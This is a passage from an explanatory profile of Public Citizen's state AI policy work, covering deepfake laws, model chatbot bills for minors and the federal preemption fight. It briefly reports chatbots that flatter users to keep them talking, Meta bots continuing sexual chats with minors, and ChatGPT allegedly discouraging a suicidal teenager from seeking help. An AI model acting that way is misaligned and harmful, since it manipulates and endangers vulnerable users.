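Beller said that five states had passed laws the year before that covered only images of minors, and that four of them had since introduced bills to protect everyone. When Kawasaki asked about child pornography, Beller said that many states were updating their laws to include deepfakes, and that most of the updates covered possession as well as distribution.

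Laws on intimate images have faced less political opposition and, so far, have fared better in court. In May 2026, Minnesota banned "nudification," the use of AI to make nude images of real people, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. X.AI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July, days before the ban took effect. The court has twice refused to block the ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge gave weight to the company's delay in suing, so the free speech question remains open there as well.

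### The Texas bills

In the 2025 Texas session, Beller wrote testimony on two bills on intimate deepfakes with Adrian Shelley, who heads Public Citizen's Texas office. In *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 441*, they urged a House committee to expand civil liability for making, soliciting, sharing or promoting such images. In *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of HB 581*, they asked a Senate committee to advance a bill on intimate deepfakes of children. Both bills became law and took effect on 1 September 2025.

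The two documents share most of their text. They repeat the 98 and 99 percent figures and describe a New Jersey high school where AI-generated intimate images of more than 30 girls circulated in October 2023. They also cite a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in which 15 percent of students knew of at least one intimate deepfake of someone connected with their school. The testimony converts this into an estimate that about 2.3 million public high school students have heard of a case. Many of them may have heard of the same one, so the estimate is a poor measure of the number of victims. Another figure, a tenfold rise in deepfake fraud from 2022 to 2023, has no clear connection to intimate images.

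### Twenty-five states

Early in 2025, Beller said in Public Citizen's *In New Legislative Sessions, State Legislators Push for Bipartisan AI Regulations* that she hoped "all or nearly all U.S. states" would have laws against these abuses by the end of the year. In January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes, up from 32 a year earlier, and 28 with laws on election deepfakes, up from 21.

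In May 2025, Montana became the 25th state on Public Citizen's list of states with laws regulating election deepfakes. In Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Beller called it "incredibly heartening" that bills were still moving without a major federal election ahead, and urged the other half of the states and Congress to follow. Public Citizen also warned in the announcement about a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The count of 25 covers enacted laws, whether or not states can enforce them. A judge had blocked most of California's 2024 law by then, and the rulings against Hawaii and Montana came in 2026.

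## Late 2025 and 2026: chatbots, federal preemption and a new post

Beller (2025) wrote in *Regulating AI in the States*, an article for Public Citizen's newsletter, that the election deepfake initiative had grown in two years into a broader program, with contacts among lawmakers of both parties in most states. By late 2025 the group had drafted five model bills. *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, a commentary by Beller, Branch and colleagues from earlier that year, lists three of them. One covers election deepfakes, one covers intimate deepfakes, and one requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, a subject Beller had also covered in Alaska. The newest bill, on companion chatbots, is the fourth, and neither text identifies the fifth.

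Companion chatbots simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Beller argued that companies usually design them to keep people talking, so they tend to agree with users even when they say something troubling. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which Meta's chatbots continued sexual conversations with users who had identified themselves as minors. She also cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old with suicidal thoughts whom ChatGPT allegedly discouraged from seeking help. A Common Sense Media survey found that 72 percent of teens had used an AI companion and a little over half used one at least a few times a month. Beller's statement that 72 percent of teens interact with AI companions makes regular use sound more common than it is.

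### The chatbot model law

Public Citizen wrote the new bill with the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* bars companies from offering three "restricted human-like AI features" to anyone under 18:

- feeling simulation, in which a chatbot presents itself as human or sentient, or as having emotions or desires;
- relationship simulation, in which it acts as a friend, romantic partner, therapist or main source of emotional support;
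- companionship nudging, in which it prompts the user to come back for support or company.

Anyone who operates or distributes a chatbot with these features must use reasonable age verification to keep minors away from them. They may offer minors and unverified users a version without the features. A 15-year-old could still use a chatbot for homework, but an adult who wanted a companion would have to prove their age. The text doesn't explain what makes a verification system "reasonable," which matters a good deal for privacy.

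The bill covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to dedicated companion apps. That breadth makes sense given the Raine case, which involved a general-purpose product. But the ban on simulating feelings could also prohibit a homework helper from telling a child it would love to hear more about volcanoes. Courts might read the ban narrowly, but a cautious company would probably remove such language from its version for minors.

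For users of all ages, companies must also detect and respond to conversations in which a user expresses an intent to harm themselves or others, and must collect only the data they need. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. Minors and their parents can sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for their actual losses if those are higher. They can also sue as a class, which could make the total large for a popular service.

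In a note to lawmakers, Public Citizen recommends a transition period in which companies would accept no new minors and phase out existing users' access slowly, because sudden changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in people who depended on them.

### The People-First bill

In January 2026, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) published a rival model bill, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. It treats chatbots as products, like cars or phone chargers, and protects adults as well as children.

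| | Public Citizen's chatbot model law | People-First bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main group protected | Users under 18 | Users of all ages |
| Companion features | Off limits to minors | Legal, but data limits make them harder to personalize |
| Age verification | Required | Not required |
| Use of chats | Only the minimum data needed | No ad targeting, no training on minors' chats, and training on adults' chats only with consent |
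| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Not required | Before the first reply, every hour, and whenever a user asks |
| Injuries to users | No separate liability rule | Company liable even if it took all reasonable care |
| Minimum damages in a user's lawsuit | $100 per incident | $5,000 per data violation, or $5,000 in total for notice violations |

The bills are based on different ideas about what causes the harm. If the simulated relationship is the problem, the People-First bill leaves it mostly intact, because an hourly reminder won't do much for a teenager who already knows that the companion is software. Public Citizen's bill does little to protect adults from companies that profit from intimate conversations. A state could pass both but would have to reconcile their rules on data.

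More than 70 organizations endorsed the People-First bill, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The Young People's Alliance is one of them, so it has backed both approaches. Public Citizen is not on the list, and no source explains why.

### Claypool's report and the evidence on harm

Five days after the People-First bill came out, Public Citizen published its own case for regulation, *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026). In it, Rick Claypool, a research director in the office of the group's president, concluded that companion chatbots are "unsafe and defective, especially for children and adolescents." He thanked Beller and J.B. Branch, who leads the group's federal AI work, for feedback and contributions, and reprinted the chatbot model law as an appendix.

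The report counts at least 337 companion products on the market, more than a third of them released in 2025. It also covers research that complicates its conclusion. In a survey of 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3 percent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. A Harvard Business School study found that 15-minute conversations over a week reduced loneliness in adults. But Claypool also cites a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users were lonelier and socialized less. That finding fits Claypool's argument, but lonely people may spend more time with chatbots to begin with.

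The Congressional Research Service (2026) was similarly cautious in August 2026, noting that typical users may report positive experiences and that much of what researchers know comes from short studies or company disclosures. So far, there is stronger evidence that chatbots can fail badly in a crisis than there is about how months of ordinary use affect teenagers. That supports the model law's emergency rule more firmly than its ban on simulated friendship, although a legislature may reasonably choose to be careful with children before long-term studies exist.

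### Chatbot laws in the 2026 sessions

Public Citizen launched a chatbot bill tracker in mid-April 2026 that listed three states with laws and 27 with pending bills. Beller said in the announcement that "common sense protections cannot come soon enough." *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) gave a slightly lower number of states with pending bills, and the outlet later mentioned corrected data from Public Citizen.

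The tracker listed eight states with laws on 20 May and 11 on 23 June. The June version of Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* also sorts bills by how much they protect minors, but most enacted laws offer only limited protection. Nine of the 13 address only "extreme harms." California's, for example, requires safety protocols and a disclosure that the user is talking to a machine. Only Washington's law is labeled "protects minors from manipulative features," which is the aim of the model law, though Georgia's covers some of those features. Fourteen bills with the same label as Washington's had failed, as had several weaker bills whose protections parents could override.

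New York may join Washington. Its legislature unanimously passed a bill with that label in early June, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies that urged Governor Hochul to sign it. Later that month, the tracker still listed the bill as passed but not enacted.

The People-First approach did no better. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) named Arizona and Vermont as the first states with bills based on it, and listed others where its sponsors were talking to lawmakers. The tracker has bills with a "data privacy approach" in six of those states, and they are probably versions of the same text. Five of the six bills had failed by late June, and Arizona's hadn't moved past introduction.

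Companies had their own preferred wording. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found bills in several states that resembled Oregon's but contained similarly worded exemptions for industry. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but it is unknown whether it helped write them. A spokesperson for The Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of giving legislators full bill texts. Public Citizen also does this, openly under its own name. In 2026, legislators who wanted a chatbot bill could choose among several ready-made drafts, and the milder ones passed more often.

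### The fight over federal preemption

All of this work depends on states keeping the power to regulate AI. The proposal that Public Citizen had warned about in May 2025 would have removed most of that power. Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) points out that the section offered no federal oversight in exchange. Public Citizen warned senators that the section would threaten state laws on elections and intimate deepfakes.

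The Senate struck the provision on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Beller and her co-authors later wrote that "we fought back—and won." Public Citizen did fight the provision, but a vote that lopsided had many causes.

Supporters of preemption then tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 10 December, Branch (2025) testified to a House committee against efforts to preempt state AI laws. The next day President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so this one relies partly on court action against states over AI rules that the attorney general considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025).

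In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress that included preemption of state AI laws. According to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*, Public Citizen's Weissman said it would effectively mean no regulation of AI in the United States, with one narrow exception.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *AI* (2026), a monthly report by the law firm Mintz, explains that the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have to disclose information about their models and pay for outside audits. States could still regulate what happens after a model's release.

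Under that draft, election deepfake laws would survive, since they apply to people who distribute fakes. Most of Public Citizen's model chatbot law probably would too, because it regulates companies that operate or distribute chatbots. A new Tennessee law that forbids training a chatbot to be manipulative would be at greater risk, because training happens before release.

The sponsors hadn't formally introduced the draft by July. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. States had meanwhile ignored the president's warning. By 1 July, more than half of them had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

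### The case for one national rule, and Beller's answer

The case for a single rule is strongest for chatbots. A company that puts one online reaches users in every state and has to follow all their laws. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that states define "chatbot" so differently that similar systems may face different requirements. One state might require age verification and another hourly notices. Large companies can afford lawyers for this, but a small tutoring company may not be able to. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* is sympathetic to the states but also acknowledges the risk of "a patchwork of uneven mandates." Model laws could reduce the problem if states copied them closely, but the tracker shows that states mostly haven't.

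The argument is weaker for election deepfakes. Those laws mainly govern campaigns, consultants and committees, which already follow different election rules in each state.

In 2026, Maryland became the 30th state on Public Citizen's list of states with election deepfake laws. In Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Beller urged the remaining 20 states to act before the midterm elections. Because the federal government had failed to act on "almost any AI issue," she said, Congress should protect the states' authority and "not preempt state action."

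In 2024 she had said that a federal law would be better for consistency. The two positions are compatible if she wants Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. The commentary she co-wrote in 2025 suggests she does, since it opposes the moratorium and calls for federal rules on labeling, product liability and independent audits. But states could still add different rules of their own, so full consistency would require some preemption. In 2026 she objected to preemption by a Congress that had passed almost nothing, and she hasn't said publicly whether she would accept it as part of a strong federal law.

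### A new title and a divided portfolio

Beller became Director of State AI Governance and Technology between mid-April and late July 2026. The mid-April announcement of the chatbot tracker listed her as an organizing manager, and a late July copy of her staff page has the new title. The mid-April date is less certain, since press releases don't always use a person's current title.

Branch has the matching federal post, Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy. Public Citizen's *Staff* lists Branch under Congress Watch and Beller under the president's office. Branch's work includes AI accountability, data privacy, product safety and children's safety online. Beller covers some of the same subjects in state legislatures, and she is the listed contact for the chatbot tracker.

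The division isn't strict. The Berkman Klein Center's *J.B. Branch* credits Branch with policy materials used in both state and federal debates. Preemption concerns both of them, because Congress would decide on it and it could override the state laws Beller works on.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing advanced AI systems that they say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). No source connects Beller to the case, and no public statement by her from August 2026 or later has been found.
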